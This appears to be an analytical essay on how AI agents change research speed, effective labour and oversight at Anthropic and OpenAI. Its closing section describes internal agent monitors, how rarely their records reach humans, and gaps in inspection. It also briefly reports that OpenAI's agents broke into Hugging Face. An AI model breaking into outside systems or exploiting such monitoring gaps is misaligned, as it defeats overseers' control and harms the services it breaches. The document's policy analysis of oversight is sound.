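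Anthropic used its own models to rate its own work. If the ratings were too high, they would inflate the 26% figure, but they would probably have inflated February's figure too, so the increase is better evidence than the 26% itself. The share could also grow without agents replacing any human effort, because staff may give agents small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

### OpenAI's research intern

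OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days.

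Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research often has uncertain outcomes, so the agents' record on it may well be worse.

OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because one company measured running time and the other rated tasks.

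### METR's check on Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether agents speed up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

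METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)). Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

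Readers cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

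Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI has sped up its research have been close to a factor of two, a threshold in its safety policy. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

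On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future research.

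### Why an agent is not one researcher

Anthropic had roughly eight to thirteen agents running for each member of its technical staff, based on the earlier estimate of 2,300 to 3,600 staff. If each agent did the work of one researcher, Anthropic's research labour would have grown about tenfold, and a mere doubling of progress would be hard to explain.

Agent counts measure how many programs are running at the same time. An engineer may start ten agents on one fault and keep only the best answer. Agents can also start further agents, and OpenAI includes these in its figures for simultaneous use. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the tenth copy usually adds less than the tenth human colleague would. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise notes that the 3.1 agent-workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

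Agents can also be far better than people at one task and still need direction on another. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which models tried to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This task has a clear score, whereas choosing what to study next does not. In a separate test of research judgement, models chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked the 129 cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would compare with researchers on typical decisions.

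Employees' impressions are also unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

### Effective research labour

A better way to include agents is to estimate how much they add to each person's output. Effective research labour, *E*, is the number of people, *N*, multiplied by a productivity factor, *q*:

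*E* = *N* × *q*.

A factor of 2 means that each person does as much research with AI as two people would without it. The factors below are illustrative.

| Productivity factor | Effective labour of 1,000 people | People needed to do the work of 1,000 without AI | Effective labour of 1,000 people if experiments take half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 833 | 1,091 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,333 |
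| 5 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,667 |

The last column accounts for limited computing power. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five for people's work and five for experiments that have to wait for chips. If staff become five times as productive, their work takes one month, but the project still takes six, so it goes only 1.67 times as fast. Even infinitely productive staff could at most double its speed. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly reasons that faster coding can raise output only by a limited amount if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

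Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. In one of the company's scenarios, a firm of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would have to be at least 100 times as productive, and the firm would probably need far more computing power as well.

Scarce computing power limits how much faster a company can go, but it does not necessarily increase the number of staff needed to keep the old pace. In the example, 200 people with a factor of 5 would finish the human work in five months, and the whole project would still take ten months. This assumes the agents do not use up chips needed for the experiments.

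METR's findings allow a rough estimate of the productivity factor at Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If people's work is the only limit on research, the productivity factor is also about 1.7. If experiments take up half of research time, it is about 5. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the effective labour from headcount and the pace of progress alone. They also need to know what limits research, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

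Agents complicate the count of safety researchers in the same way. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing, and about 12% of its computing for AI-driven research, on safety work. The company warned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing, so neither percentage shows how much of its effective labour went into safety.

### Whether fewer people would be enough

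About 270 researchers and engineers produced DeepSeek-V4. If agents made each of them twice as productive, 135 people could do the same work. At five times the productivity, 54 could. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project within a year, the chance that at least one person reports it would fall from 93% with 270 people to 74% with 135 and 42% with 54.

Strikes would also become harder. In the earlier example of 500 core researchers and a project that needs 200, more than 300 must refuse to work on the project to stop it. If agents doubled the core researchers' productivity, the project would need only 100, and more than 400 would have to refuse. With a fivefold increase, it would need 40, and more than 460 would have to refuse.

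But agents may do little to replace the most essential researchers. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company might therefore need fewer engineers but nearly as many core researchers. If a researcher's agents do the work of four colleagues, that researcher's refusal to work could do more damage than before, because the agents' work would stop too, at least until someone else learned to direct them.

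The leading companies have not used agents to reduce their headcount. Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in the year to September 2026, and each new employee could become a whistleblower or go on strike. Agents more clearly reduce the number of people a small secret project would need, but it would also need access to good agents. Much of the evidence for faster progress at Anthropic comes from models it has not released. Outsiders would have to steal those models, develop equally capable ones or work without them.

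Researchers' leverage will probably still decline if agents learn to plan and judge research, but how soon is uncertain. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, but he accepts that the estimates could be wrong. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this view and had changed it several times during the assessment.

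### Whether agents are easier to watch

A company can record everything an agent does on its computers, but not what two researchers say to each other over lunch. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on the main internal platform before it takes effect. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which the monitor had blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. An inspector with access to such records could search them for restricted research and see who had ordered it, without relying on interviews.

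People read few of these records, however. A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and only about 50 of them reach a human. Inspectors would have to trust AI to choose what they saw, or build their own tools to search the rest. The records also help only if someone notices a problem in time. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

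The company owns its agents' records and may not want to share them. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but not unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. A secret project could delete its records or never keep any. Searching agents' records can also intrude on employees' privacy, because the records include the instructions people gave the agents.

Computing power is harder to hide, and OpenAI's figures show how closely a company can track it. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber risks. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. An inspector who watched only Astra would have seen a large drop in research and missed the shift to other models. Inspectors would therefore need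 to account for all of a company's chips, including those it uses to run agents.

This would work less well for small teams. Fifty people using agents at the median rate for OpenAI's researchers would spend about $30,000 a day, which a front company could pass off as ordinary software development. Inspectors might not notice the team until it moved to a large cluster to train a frontier model.
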